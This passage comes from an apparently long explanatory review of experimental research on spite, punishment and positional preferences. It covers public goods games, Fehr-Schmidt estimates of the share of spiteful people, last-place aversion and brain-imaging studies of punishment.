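When players could punish, average earnings per round rose from 25.6 to 27.9 tokens in Boston and from 26.9 to 27.7 in Copenhagen. In the new Istanbul experiment, contributions were 4.8 tokens higher with punishment, which was worth about 2.9 tokens per player per round. But players bought about 1.8 punishment points each per round, which destroyed a little over 7 tokens. About a third of those points were antisocial punishment, given to people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. Without those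 points, and with everything else unchanged, earnings would have been about 22 tokens, still below the 23.6 of the students who could not punish. So even the punishment of free riders alone cost more than it brought in.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, studied how much the result depends on the rules. They had 7,100 people play online under 360 sets of conditions, varying 14 features such as group size, the number of rounds, the price of punishment and whether players could chat. They ran each game with and without punishment. They measured efficiency on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes everything and no money is lost to punishment.

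On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had, but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave with new conditions, efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, an only marginally significant drop. The effect varied widely with the conditions. In the second wave, whose figures are more reliable because each game was repeated 8 to 12 times, punishment lowered efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 under one set of conditions and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 under another.

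Punishment did more good when players could talk, and Alsobay and colleagues' statistical model lost three times as much accuracy without this information as without any other. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could also chat. The researchers suggest that groups who talk can agree on what each member owes and whom to punish, which would reduce arbitrary or vengeful punishment, but they didn't test this directly. The ratio between what punishers pay and what targets lose, which has been studied heavily, hardly improved the model's predictions. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results, and none did better than the model.

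Alsobay and colleagues recruited all their players from two online platforms and did not compare populations, so their experiment cannot show whether chat would have helped the students in Athens or Muscat. Their players also contributed 73 percent without any punishment, while the students in 2008 contributed between 25 and 58 percent, so punishment had less room to help. But players from the same platforms gained a great deal from punishment under some rules and lost a great deal under others. Some of the gap between cities may therefore depend on the rules Herrmann and colleagues chose, which let strangers fine one another but not talk.

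## Will people accept less income to stay ahead of others?

When Claessens and colleagues tested British and American adults, hardly anyone consistently paid to get ahead of a stranger. But in surveys, about a third of people say they would rather earn less if others earned even less. Economists call this a positional preference because it depends on how one's income compares with others' as well as on its amount. People may hold this preference out of spite, but also because being ahead can be useful.

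### Choosing between two worlds

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked Americans to choose between two imaginary worlds, one in which they had more than other people and one in which everyone had more but they had less than others. The questions covered income, looks, vacation time and other goods. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that quotes their papers, lists attractiveness and intelligence among the goods for which people most often chose to be ahead, and vacation time as the good for which they did so least often. In a later survey (2005), health and safety were among the goods for which relative position mattered least.

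A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias gives figures that seem to come from the later survey. People chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. The lower income was chosen by 33 percent, and by 48 percent when all the amounts were four times as large.

These answers are weak evidence of spite. If "others" are treated as one person, then under the Fehr-Schmidt formula the smaller income is worth 50 − 25β and the larger one 100 − 100α, in thousands of dollars. A person prefers the smaller income when α exceeds 0.5 + β/4. Someone with a β of zero will choose it if their α is above 0.5, to avoid being far behind. The respondents were also choosing a world to live in, so they may not have thought of themselves as making anyone poorer.

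The threshold is the same at both income levels, so the formula can't explain why more people chose the lead when the amounts were larger. A more likely reason is that people on $50,000 need the extra money more. The largest recent survey offers some support. In *Revisiting Positional Choice* (2024), Behringer, Endres and van Treeck questioned 1,552 adults in Germany in December 2022 and found some sign that people satisfied with their income chose the lead more often.

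A survey in Germany asked people whether they would rather have €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, or €4,000 while others had €6,000. They could also say that they had no preference. For income, 32.8 percent chose to be ahead of others, compared with 25.3 percent for leisure and 16.4 percent for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose to be ahead than chose the higher absolute level. Most earlier surveys of this kind used students or other easily recruited groups, and the main exception, in Sweden, had only 335 respondents.

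People who said they often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose being ahead of others for every item except debt, although for leisure the link disappeared once Behringer and colleagues controlled for other attitudes. This suggests that the answers reflect a concern with standing, but people may compare themselves with others because they hate being behind rather than because they like being ahead.

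A critical review, *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, argues that survey answers depend on the survey's design and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. The German results support part of this criticism. About 24 percent of respondents had no preference about leisure and 38 percent had none about debt, and a survey without a "no preference" option would have forced them to choose a side.

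### What a lead can buy

Some people may choose to stay ahead of others because they expect to profit from it. In Harvard Magazine, Solnick and Hemenway suggested that people don't want to pay for the education of other people's children because those children will compete with their own. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that falling behind often has large economic costs as well as causing bad feelings. If everyone's income rises, two suitors are still competing for the same partner, and there are no more houses near the best school than before.

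This would explain why intelligence and looks are more positional than leisure. A bright child gains an advantage when other children are less bright, whereas a long vacation is just as restful if the neighbors have a longer one. Behringer and colleagues told respondents that prices would be the same in both worlds, which removes some of the practical reasons for wanting a lead, but not competition for jobs, partners or school places.

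A laboratory experiment can remove nearly all the practical benefits of a higher rank. The participants can be anonymous strangers playing for a few dollars, with a ranking that ends with the session. A player who still wants a higher rank must value the rank itself or have some other motive that the game leaves in place.

### Competitors

In *Relative Payoffs and Happiness*, Charness and Grosskopf (2000) asked students in Barcelona to choose between two divisions of money, in decisions designed to separate the desire for equality, for the largest total and for being ahead of others. Most students disregarded relative payoffs and chose the larger total. In one decision, 88 percent took the egalitarian option and 12 percent the "downgrading" one, according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Charness & Grosskopf (2001)*.

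The 12 percent is much lower than the share who choose the lead in surveys, but the use of real money is only one possible reason for the difference. In the surveys, people who gave up the lead fell far behind. In the Barcelona decision, the alternative was equality, so a person who only disliked being behind had no reason to downgrade anyone.

Psychologists use similar choices to measure social value orientation, the weight a person gives to a stranger's payoff. The options below are invented but follow a common pattern.

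| Option | Chooser gets | Stranger gets | Lead | Who prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | Prosocial person |
| B | 110 | 60 | 50 | Individualist |
| C | 100 | 20 | 80 | Competitor |

A competitor who takes C instead of B gives up 10 so that the stranger loses 40. Making that choice requires a beta below −0.33. The chooser is never behind in any option, so a dislike of being behind can't be the motive, and competitors are much closer to the spiteful type than people who give positional answers in a survey are. Competitors are usually the smallest of the three groups, but their number depends on the test.

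One widely used test has six choices and comes from Murphy and colleagues (2011). Brown and Cason (2025), in *Local inequality and own rank preferences*, gave it to 192 students at Purdue University, and paid out only one choice in each pair, which rules out pre-emptive retaliation. The test turns a person's choices into an angle:

angle = arctan((O − 50) / (S − 50))

S is the average amount the person keeps, and O is the average amount the stranger gets. A person with an angle below about −12 degrees counts as a competitor. Someone who always chose the largest lead over the stranger would score about −16 degrees. Someone who always took the most money, and reduced the stranger's payment only when it cost them nothing, would score about −8 degrees and count as an individualist.

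A competitor and an individualist differ in only one of the test's six choices, where the competitor gives up 15 to reduce the stranger's payoff by 35. At that price of 0.43 per unit, the Fehr-Schmidt formula implies that a competitor must have a beta below −0.75. Someone with a beta of −0.5 would pay 1 to destroy 5 of an equally rich person's money, yet the test would classify them as an individualist. The test therefore identifies only people with a strong taste for being ahead, and a low share of competitors doesn't mean that few people would harm a stranger at a low price.

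### The fear of coming last

A person may care little about being ahead in general but a great deal about not being last. In *Last-Place Aversion*, Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2013) tested this with two games in which a computer assigned ranks at random. Players used screen names, sat behind blinders and collected their money in private.

In one game, 84 people in groups of six received between $1.75 and $3.00. Each could take 13 cents for sure or accept a gamble with a 75 percent chance of winning 50 cents and a 25 percent chance of losing a dollar. The two options were worth about the same on average. Players gambled 59 percent of the time overall, and players in last place gambled about 13 percentage points more often than the others. This suggests that they disliked being last, but it doesn't suggest spite, because winning the gamble took nothing from anyone.

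The other game is closer to the question of spite. Six players had $1, $2 and so on up to $6. Each then decided who should get an extra $2, and those in the middle ranks had to choose between the person directly above them and the person directly below. The choice didn't change a player's own pay, but a player who gave the $2 to the person below fell behind that person.

Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a player's rank should make no difference. Giving to the poorer neighbor moves the chooser from $1 ahead of that neighbor to $1 behind, while giving to the richer neighbor puts the chooser another $2 behind. The first option is better by α + β, divided by the number of other players, whatever the chooser's rank. Only a person whose β is below −α, who enjoys being ahead more than they dislike being behind, gives to the richer neighbor, and they do so at every rank.

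Players gave to the poorer person 75 percent of the time. Those in the top half of the ranking did so more than 80 percent of the time, but the second-to-last player did so less than 60 percent of the time. Another 72 people played in groups of eight, and the second-to-last player was again the least likely to give to the person below. Denying money to the poorest player in order to stay above them fits the no-gain version of spite, though the case is mild because the poorest player keeps what they had.

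Kuziemko and colleagues also surveyed low-wage workers in the United States. Support for raising the minimum wage was generally over 80 percent, but significantly lower among people earning up to a dollar more than the minimum, who might have ended up on the lowest wage after an increase. Unlike players in the laboratory games, these workers may also have had practical objections.

### Does the fear of coming last hold up?

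FORRT's *Last-Place Aversion*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the laboratory result, by Camerer and colleagues (2016), and records it as a failure because it did not produce a significant effect in the original direction.

Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020) also did not find last-place aversion when they repeated the giving game in *Last word not yet spoken*. They estimated that they had over a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The true chance was probably lower, because they counted repeated choices by the same person as separate observations.

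The effect did appear when players kept the same rank throughout the session instead of getting a new one each round. These players particularly disliked being last, and at most ranks they also disliked being overtaken. A lasting rank may matter more to people than one that changes every few minutes. But the researchers collected a second wave of data only for the fixed-rank versions, and others would need to repeat the result before it could outweigh two failures to find it.

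People who dislike being overtaken may want to preserve the existing ranking, whoever is at the top, rather than their own lead. *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that adults in several cultures were twice as likely to reject a proposed transfer of money if it would reverse the existing income ranking. The aversion was exceptionally strong among nomadic Tibetan herders, who have little contact with markets.

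People who want a high rank may also work for it. In *First-place loving and last-place loathing*, Gill, Kissová and colleagues (2017) used a task that required real effort to study how people respond to their rank. Brown and Cason report that the study found a strong aversion to the lowest rank and a wish for the highest. Someone who works harder to rise pushes others down the ranking without necessarily wanting them to be worse off.

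Brown and Cason's experiment let students improve their rank by taking money from someone else. The students played in groups of eight, with earnings from $6 to $20 in $2 steps. In each of 60 rounds, a student could move money from one other member of the group to another but could not change their own earnings. In half of the rounds they could move up to $3.60, enough to drop the person ranked directly above them to a lower rank than their own.

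Most students used this power to reduce inequality. They moved money about 90 percent of the time, most often from the richest member to the poorest. They overtook someone in about 12 percent of the cases where they could. Even this figure overstates how often they sought a higher rank, because a second-richest player who takes from the richest to help the poorest also improves their own rank.

The students also showed little fear of coming last. When those in second-to-last place could move enough money to the poorest player to fall into last place themselves, they did so 48 percent of the time. Players near the bottom were no more likely than others to take money from the person directly above them.

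Overtaking rose from about 12 to over 18 percent of cases when students first played a game of chance against a partner with the same starting income, with the loser paying the winner a dollar. After this game, second-to-last players moved themselves into last place only 28 percent of the time. Most of the increase in overtaking came from losers, who often took money from the person who had just beaten them.

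Losing may have made these students care more about rank, or they may have wanted revenge. The experiment can't separate these motives because the winner was always directly above the loser. A referee suggested repeating it with a $3 prize, which would put the winner two places above the loser. A loser who wanted revenge would then have to take from the winner, while one who only wanted to climb would still take from the next person up.

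## What share of people is spiteful when preferences are estimated from choices?

Brown and Cason could count how often students overtook someone, but not measure how much each student wanted to be ahead. Economists try to measure this by using many choices by the same person to estimate alpha and beta in the Fehr-Schmidt formula. Alpha is the weight on being behind, and beta is the weight on being ahead. Someone with a positive alpha and a negative beta counts as spiteful. Published estimates of the spiteful share range from zero to 20 percent, and the share is a little below 10 percent in studies designed to detect spiteful people.

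### Reading the numbers off a switching point

In *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*, Kerschbamer (2015) proposed a short test made of lists of choices. In an example with the same structure but invented amounts, a player chooses repeatedly between an equal split, which gives the player and a stranger 10 euros each, and an unequal one. The stranger's amount in the unequal split is 15 euros in one list and 5 in the other. In both lists, the player's own amount in the unequal split rises from 7 to 13 euros.

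Anyone who prefers more money to less will switch from the equal split to the unequal one at most once in each list. In the list where the stranger gets 15, the unequal split is worth m − α(15 − m) to a player who receives m. The player is indifferent between the two splits when α = (m − 10)/(15 − m). In the list where the stranger gets 5, the player is indifferent when β = (m − 10)/(m − 5).

| Player's own amount in the unequal split | Alpha that makes the player indifferent (stranger gets 15) | Beta that makes the player indifferent (stranger gets 5) |
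|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.38 | −1.50 |
| 8 | −0.29 | −0.67 |
| 9 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 13 | 1.50 | 0.38 |

If a player turns down 11 against the stranger's 15 but accepts 12, their alpha lies between 0.25 and 0.67. If the same player turns down 8 against the stranger's 5 but accepts 9, their beta lies between −0.67 and −0.25, so the player is spiteful. A list gives only a range for each value, and smaller steps make the range narrower.

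A player who takes 9 and 5 instead of 10 each is in effect burning money, since they give up 1 to remove 5. For a total cost c and a total amount destroyed d, the burning condition given earlier says that someone who starts level burns only when

β < −c/(d − c)

At a price of 1 for 5, this gives the −0.25 in the table. Claessens and colleagues let people pay 10 pence to remove 30, which put the threshold at −0.5 for someone who was level with the other person, so their experiment could miss people with a milder taste for being ahead. Any negative beta is enough if burning is free, and no beta is enough if burning costs as much as it destroys.

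Kerschbamer's test identifies spiteful people by whether they will pay to lower the stranger's income when behind and when ahead. The formula is needed only to turn a switching point into a number. The test assumes that a person's attitude can change only where incomes are equal, so it would not fit someone who thinks a 20 percent lead is fair and a 30 percent lead is unfair. In *How to elicit distributional preferences*, Krawczyk and Le Lec modified the test to check this assumption and found that it generally holds.

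### Inferring spite from refusals

Older estimates came from games that experimenters had run for other purposes. Fehr and Schmidt chose values to match earlier ultimatum games, with an alpha of 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.5 for 30 percent, 1 for 30 percent and 4 for 10 percent. For beta they used 0, 0.25 and 0.6. They ruled out negative values of beta, so their spiteful share is zero by assumption.

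Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, made the opposite choice. His players do not compare incomes at all. Each has a coefficient a, between −1 and 1, which is positive for an altruist and negative for a spiteful person, and their satisfaction is

U_i = x_i + [(a_i + λ·a_j)/(1 + λ)] · x_j

The parameter λ measures how much people's attitude toward another person depends on that person's character. If λ is zero, a spiteful player is equally spiteful to everybody. If it is positive, players are kinder to opponents they believe are kind and harsher to those they believe are spiteful.

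Levine used the 130 demands from the last of ten rounds of a $10 ultimatum game played in four countries. Proposers asked to keep about $5 in 28 percent of cases, about $6 in 52 percent and about $7 or more in 20 percent. Responders accepted all the $5 demands, 82 percent of the $6 demands and 65 percent of the $7 demands. He assumed three types of player, one for each demand, so his spiteful share of 20 percent is the share of proposers who asked for about $7 or more.

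| Type | Share | Demand | Coefficient a | Weight on a dollar held by an average stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | 20% | $7 | −0.90 | −0.69 |
| Normal | 52% | $6 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Altruistic | 28% | $5 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Fixed spite could not explain these data. To match the refusals, a normal player has to be indifferent between taking nothing and taking $3 while the proposer gets $7. With λ at zero this requires 3 + 7a = 0, or an a of −0.43. But a proposer that hostile would get $3.71 worth of satisfaction from demanding $7 and only $3.43 from demanding $6, and most players demanded $6. Levine solved this by setting λ at 0.45. The normal player then puts a weight of −0.43 on the money of a proposer who has shown spite by demanding $7, and half that on the money of an average stranger. Normal players' motive for refusing is therefore closer to retaliation than to spite, but they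 make only about one in six of the refusals in his model. The rest come from spiteful players, whose weight of −0.69 on an average stranger's money is enough to make them refuse both the $6 and the $7 demands.

The 20 percent estimate is doubtful. A selfish proposer who slightly overestimated the chance of acceptance could also have demanded $7, because that demand earned about $4.60 on average, compared with about $4.90 for $6 and $5 for an equal split. The model has no term for being behind, so every refusal that comes from disliking inequality counts as hostility to the proposer. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, someone with an alpha above 0.75 would refuse $3 out of $10 without any spite.

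Levine's estimates can be checked against money burning. A player in his model pays 1 to destroy 5 if their weight on the stranger's money is below −0.2. The normal type's weight is slightly below that, so the model predicts that 72 percent of people will burn at that price, whatever the two incomes are. The Rennes deciders, who faced this price, burned in a quarter of cases, and 39 percent never burned. Because the normal type is so close to the threshold, a small change in its coefficient would correct the prediction. But the model cannot explain why people at Rennes burned more when their income equaled the other player's than when it was lower.

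Charness and Rabin (2002) suggested a formula that allows for spite but doesn't require it. A player weights the other's money by ρ when ahead and by σ when behind. Collins, in *Distribution*, shows that this is the Fehr-Schmidt formula rearranged, with β = ρ and α = −σ, but with no restriction on the signs. For a spiteful person, both ρ and σ are negative.

### Nine types in a national sample

*Social preferences and political attitudes* (Kerschbamer and Müller, 2020) reports the largest application of Kerschbamer's test. In May 2016, 2,794 members of the German Internet Panel, a survey based on a probability sample of people aged 16 to 75, completed the test. The equal split was 10 euros each. In the unequal splits, the other person got 13, 15 or 17 euros in three of the lists and 3, 5 or 7 euros in the other three. Respondents marked where in each list they would first prefer the unequal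 split.

A person can be willing to pay to help someone else, willing to pay to harm them, or unwilling to pay for either. This can differ depending on whether the person has less or more than the other, so there are nine possible types.

| | Helps when ahead | Neither when ahead | Harms when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helps when behind** | Altruistic, 3.8% | "Kiss-up", 1.7% | Equality-averse, 2.9% |
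| **Neither when behind** | Maximin (favors whoever is poorer), 7.9% | Selfish, 5.0% | "Kick-down", 1.4% |
| **Harms when behind** | Inequality-averse, 64.8% | Envious, 3.5% | Spiteful, 9.0% |

About 77 percent of these Germans would pay to harm someone richer, but only 13 percent would pay to harm someone poorer. If an experiment starts with unequal incomes and lets the poorer player burn the richer player's money, most of those who burn will therefore be people who would not burn the money of an equal or poorer stranger.

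The spiteful share was almost the same among the 144 students in the sample, at 9.6 percent. That is only about 14 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 6 to 16 percent. Students were less often inequality-averse (49 percent) and more often maximin or altruistic. Men were slightly more likely than women to be spiteful (9.8 percent against 8.2 percent), but the difference could easily be chance.

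### How many types do the data contain?

Real people do not switch neatly at one point. Faced with the same choice twice, they may answer differently, so economists often use a random-utility model, in which the better option is only more likely to win. In a common version, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

1/(1 + e^(−k(U_A − U_B)))

where k measures how consistently the person follows their preferences. Take the choice between 10 each and 9 against 5, with k equal to 2. For a person with a beta of −0.4, the unequal split is worth 10.6 and they take it 77 percent of the time. For a selfish person it is worth 9, but they still take it 12 percent of the time, by mistake. One destructive choice is therefore weak evidence of spite. Seven out of ten would be over 8,000 times more likely from the spiteful person than from the selfish one. The estimation consists of finding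 the values of alpha, beta and k that make a person's whole set of choices most likely.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, used this approach on 174 Swiss students. They used a finite mixture model, which finds a small number of groups, each with its own preferences, that best account for everybody's choices, without defining the types in advance. Three groups fitted best, and models with two or four groups sorted people less clearly. About 40 percent of the students were strong altruists, who would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when they were ahead. About half were moderate altruists, who would pay 15 cents. The remaining 10 percent were averse to being behind. They would pay to reduce a richer person's income but were indifferent to a poorer person's.

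Bruhin and colleagues write that this last group would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone richer, but that appears to be a slip. One of their estimates of the group's alpha is 0.437, and with that value their formula gives about 30 cents. The 78-cent figure results from treating a negative weight as positive.

Bruhin and colleagues found neither a spiteful group nor a selfish one. Their simulations showed that their method would have detected a selfish group if there had been one, but it could still have missed a spiteful group as small as those found elsewhere. The group averse to being behind contained fewer than two dozen students. If several of them had a negative beta, the method would have averaged them with others whose beta was slightly positive.

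| Estimate | People | Spiteful | Averse to being behind, but not spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt | Values chosen to match ultimatum games | 0%, by assumption | 70% |
| Levine | Ultimatum players in four countries | 20% | Not in the model |
| Kerschbamer | Participants in the first run of his test | Under 7% | Under 25% |
| Kerschbamer and Müller | 2,794 German adults | 9.0% | 68.3% |
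| Kerschbamer and Müller | The 144 students among them | 9.6% | 51.4% |
| Bruhin and colleagues | 174 Swiss students | No such group | About 10% |

Estimates of how many people are averse to being behind vary much more than estimates of how many are spiteful. Kerschbamer's test put the share averse to being behind at less than 25 percent in one experiment and 68 percent in another. The share was 51 percent among the German students, so the difference is not only between students and everyone else.

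### How firm is 9 percent?

The way people answered may explain part of the gap. In the German panel, respondents marked one point per list, so even careless people gave consistent answers. Someone who always kept the equal split would be placed at the extreme end of the inequality-averse type, where the largest cluster of respondents was. A person might do this because they care about equality or because it is an easy way to finish the survey. Only 250 respondents, fewer than one in ten, were paid for their choices. This left the price of harm unchanged, because the cost and the damage were equally unlikely to be real, but it gave people little reason to think hard.

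Habit is less likely to put someone in the spiteful type, because that type requires switching late when behind and early when ahead. People who clicked at random would sometimes do this, but they should land in the equality-averse type about as often. People of that type give money to the rich and take it from the poor, which hardly any theory predicts, yet 2.9 percent of respondents fell into it. If they were mostly careless, a similar share of the sample was probably misclassified as spiteful. That would leave perhaps 6 percent who were spiteful, close to Kerschbamer's earlier result.

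The shares also depend on how strong a preference has to be to count. Kerschbamer and Müller called people selfish if they would not give up 20 cents to change the other person's income by a euro. With a limit of 80 cents, the selfish share would rise from 5 percent to at least 52, and the spiteful share would shrink, since spite would then require a beta of −4 or lower. Fehr and Charness (2024) conclude from a review of the evidence that purely self-interested people are a minority, which is true only if small sacrifices count.

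The 20-cent limit is the same as the price of burning at Rennes, where a third or more of the deciders burned when they were far ahead. The German figure for people who would harm someone poorer is much lower, at 13 percent. Staněk and colleagues classed only 1.7 percent of their students as spiteful, even though burning was free.

### Averages over 42 studies

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) collected 289 estimates of alpha, the dislike of being behind, and beta, the dislike of being ahead, from 42 studies. The average alpha was 0.47 and the average beta 0.33, so people on average dislike both. Of the 144 estimates of beta, 20 were below zero, 12 of them significantly.

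Most of these estimates describe the average or typical member of a sample, so they do not show what share of people is spiteful. If nine people in ten had a beta of 0.41 and the tenth had one of −0.4, the average would still be 0.33. Some methods could not have found a negative value. In a widely used study, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) inferred each person's alpha from an ultimatum game and beta from a dictator game, and their design could only produce betas between 0 and 1.

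The meta-analysis does not support two of Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, that alpha is never negative and that it is never smaller than beta. About 40 percent of the alphas were zero or below, and alpha was larger than beta in only 57 of 140 pairs. The two numbers were practically uncorrelated, so a person's dislike of being behind does little to predict whether they enjoy being ahead, and an experimenter who wants to count spiteful people has to measure beta directly.

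### Do the estimates predict anything else?

Binmore and Shaked (2010) accused Fehr and Schmidt of overstating the evidence for their model. They objected in particular that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen the values of alpha and beta to fit one kind of game and then presented the model as an explanation of others. Fehr and Schmidt rejected the charge in a published reply. The general question is whether parameters estimated from one set of choices predict what the same people do in another.

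Levine ran such a test. He fitted coefficients to the ultimatum game and the last move of another game, then used them to predict contributions to a common fund.

| Return to each member per token | Group size | Predicted contributions | Actual contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 28% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 28% | 24% |

This is a good match for a model with no parameters left to adjust, but it tests only the model's predictions about altruists. In the model, spiteful and normal players contribute nothing in all four cases, as selfish players would, so the result can't show how many of them are spiteful. Also, most real contributors gave only some of their tokens, while the model's players give all or none.

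Blanco and colleagues had the same people play several games. Their estimates predicted the behavior of the whole group fairly well and the behavior of individuals less well. Bruhin and colleagues predicted individuals better. Their model, which sorted students into three types, predicted who would reward and punish others in later games almost as well as separate estimates for every student did, with 12 numbers instead of 640. The model also predicted that students averse to being behind would never repay a stranger's trust, but they did when it was not too expensive.

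Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and Müller used Kerschbamer's test in an online experiment with a representative sample. The preferences it measured were the best single predictor of behavior in a trust game and a public goods game, even though the experiments were spread over more than a year. People who were generous when ahead were more trustworthy and contributed more. This suggests that beta is a fairly stable trait, at least for the majority in whom it is positive.

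There is less evidence that the spiteful label predicts anything outside the games. In the German panel, the selfish type favored redistribution less than the spiteful and envious types did, although people who enjoy being ahead might be expected to oppose it most.

### Leaving out intentions

Of these formulas, only Levine's and that of Bruhin and colleagues account for what the other person has done. Kerschbamer deliberately left out intentions, and argued that experimenters should therefore measure preferences over income in neutral choices where the other person does nothing. When they use games instead, their estimates of alpha include anger at the other player.

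In the meta-analysis, the average alpha is about 0.24 and the average beta about 0.37 in choices where the other person is passive. In games where both people act, alpha is about 0.83 and beta about 0.23. A responder with an alpha of 0.24 refuses ultimatum offers below 16 percent of the total, and one with an alpha of 0.83 refuses offers below 31 percent. The higher alpha and lower beta in games both point toward spite, so estimates of the spiteful share that come from games are probably too high. The highest estimate, Levine's 20 percent, comes from a game.

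Retaliation may not be the whole reason. Bruhin and colleagues estimated responses to kind or unkind treatment together with preferences over income, and found that the responses mattered less. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that people in a game see one another as opponents, which would weaken their wish to see the other do well. If so, the higher figure would not be an error, because the game itself would have made players more competitive. Deciders in Rennes chose different targets when the same payoffs were described differently, which is evidence that the setting can change people's preferences in this way.

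## Does harming others feel good, and to whom?

The formulas so far describe what people choose, not whether someone who burns a stranger's money enjoys it, although Jeon and Mago's version includes terms for pleasure in destroying. Researchers have looked for that pleasure with brain scans, questions about how people feel after punishing someone, and questionnaires about cruelty. Nearly all the scans are of people who had just been treated badly, so they are better evidence about revenge than about spite.

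### Revenge in the scanner

In *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment* (2004), de Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 men with positron emission tomography, which tracks blood flow, while the men decided whether to punish a partner in a trust game.

Each man was player A against seven anonymous partners in turn. Both players started with 10 money units. If A sent his 10 to player B, the experimenter quadrupled them, so that B had 50 and A had nothing. B could then send back 25 or keep everything. Both players then received another 20 units, and A had a minute to decide how many punishment points to give B, up to 20. B shared the money in three of the seven rounds and kept it all in the other four. The researchers scanned A only in those four rounds, each with different rules for punishment. They left one man out of the analysis because he had not trusted every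 partner.

| Condition | Who decided that B would keep the money | Cost to A per point | B's loss per point | Men who punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | B | 1 | 2 | 12 of 14 |
| Free | B | 0 | 2 | 14 of 14 |
| Symbolic | B | 0 | 0 | No real punishment possible |
| Chance | A random device | 1 | 2 | 3 of 14, and only a little |

In both the costly and chance conditions, A had 20 units, B had 70, and A could pay 1 to remove 2 from B. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, anyone with an alpha above 1 should pay, regardless of who caused the gap. But 12 men punished when B had chosen to keep the money and only 3 did when a machine had made the choice, so most of them were retaliating for a betrayal rather than trying to close the gap.

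The scans showed more activity in the caudate nucleus in the costly and free conditions, where A wanted to punish B and could do real damage, than in the other two. The caudate is part of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps animals and people pursue rewards.

Men with more caudate activity in the costly condition also spent more on punishment. Either heavier punishment caused more activity, or men who expected more satisfaction were willing to pay more for it. To tell these apart, de Quervain and colleagues looked at the 11 men who gave the maximum punishment when it was free. These men all punished equally, so the severity of punishment could not explain the differences in their caudate activity. Those with more activity in the free condition spent more when they had to pay. De Quervain and colleagues concluded that the activity reflects the satisfaction people expect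 from punishing.

### Why a reward area does not prove pleasure

Their conclusion goes from activity in a brain area back to a feeling, a step that Russell Poldrack (2006) called reverse inference. It is safe only if the area is rarely active without the feeling. Suppose, with invented figures, that the caudate is active in 60 percent of experiments in which people look forward to something pleasant and in 30 percent of other experiments. A researcher who thought the chance of pleasure was 50 percent before the scan should then raise it to

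0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 67 percent

The scan has made pleasure more likely, but there is still one chance in three that the researcher is wrong.

The striatum is active in many situations. *Dissociable responses to punishment in distinct striatal regions during reversal learning* (Robinson, Frank and colleagues, 2010) starts from the puzzle that its lower part responds when people learn from unpleasant outcomes as well as from rewards. In *Helping or punishing strangers*, bystanders could help the victim of an unfair split or punish the person responsible. The striatum was active on both sides of the brain in both cases, and helping and punishing did not differ significantly in a direct comparison. Activity there may therefore reflect the wish to have an effect on others, whether kind or harmful.

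The location of the activity is also a slight problem. The meta-analysis *Brain activations associated with anticipation and delivery of monetary reward* found that winning money activated almost only the lower part of the striatum, whereas the caudate activity in the punishment study was in the upper part. Earlier meta-analyses of rewards found activity in both parts, so the difference is weak evidence.

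De Quervain and colleagues had a better argument than most, because they predicted the pattern across five comparisons and linked it to how much people paid. But one of their correlations is based on 14 men and the other on 11. Both also come from points in the caudate a few millimeters from the peak of the main result. If the researchers chose those points because the correlations were strongest there, a common practice at the time, the true correlations are smaller than the published ones.

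Even if the activity reflects something welcome, it may be relief rather than enjoyment. De Quervain and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that a man feels bad as long as a cheat gets away with the money, and that punishing the cheat ends the feeling. Unlike someone who enjoys harming people, someone who punishes for relief would rather have had no reason to punish.

The scans covered the minute before the decision, so they could pick up a wish to punish but not what the men felt once they had done it. Between rounds the men rated how unfair B had been and how much they wanted to punish him, but not how satisfied they were afterwards. This matters because people can want something badly and then enjoy it very little, as many smokers do with cigarettes.

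### Insults, pain and later scans

Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 people while they received ultimatum offers. Unfair offers increased activity in the anterior insula, a region associated with pain, disgust and other unpleasant states, and the increase was larger when the offer came from a person than when it came from a computer. People whose insula responded more strongly refused more of the unfair offers. This suggests that refusals begin with an unpleasant feeling, but it leaves open whether refusing then feels good.

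The insula also responds when people cannot do harm. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* compared the ultimatum game with the impunity game, in which a refusal costs the proposer nothing. In both games, the anterior insula was more active when people received and refused unfair offers. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people control impulses and weigh options, was more active for refusals than for acceptances in the ultimatum game, but not in the impunity game. The insula therefore seems to respond to the insult, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is involved when a refusal can hurt the proposer.

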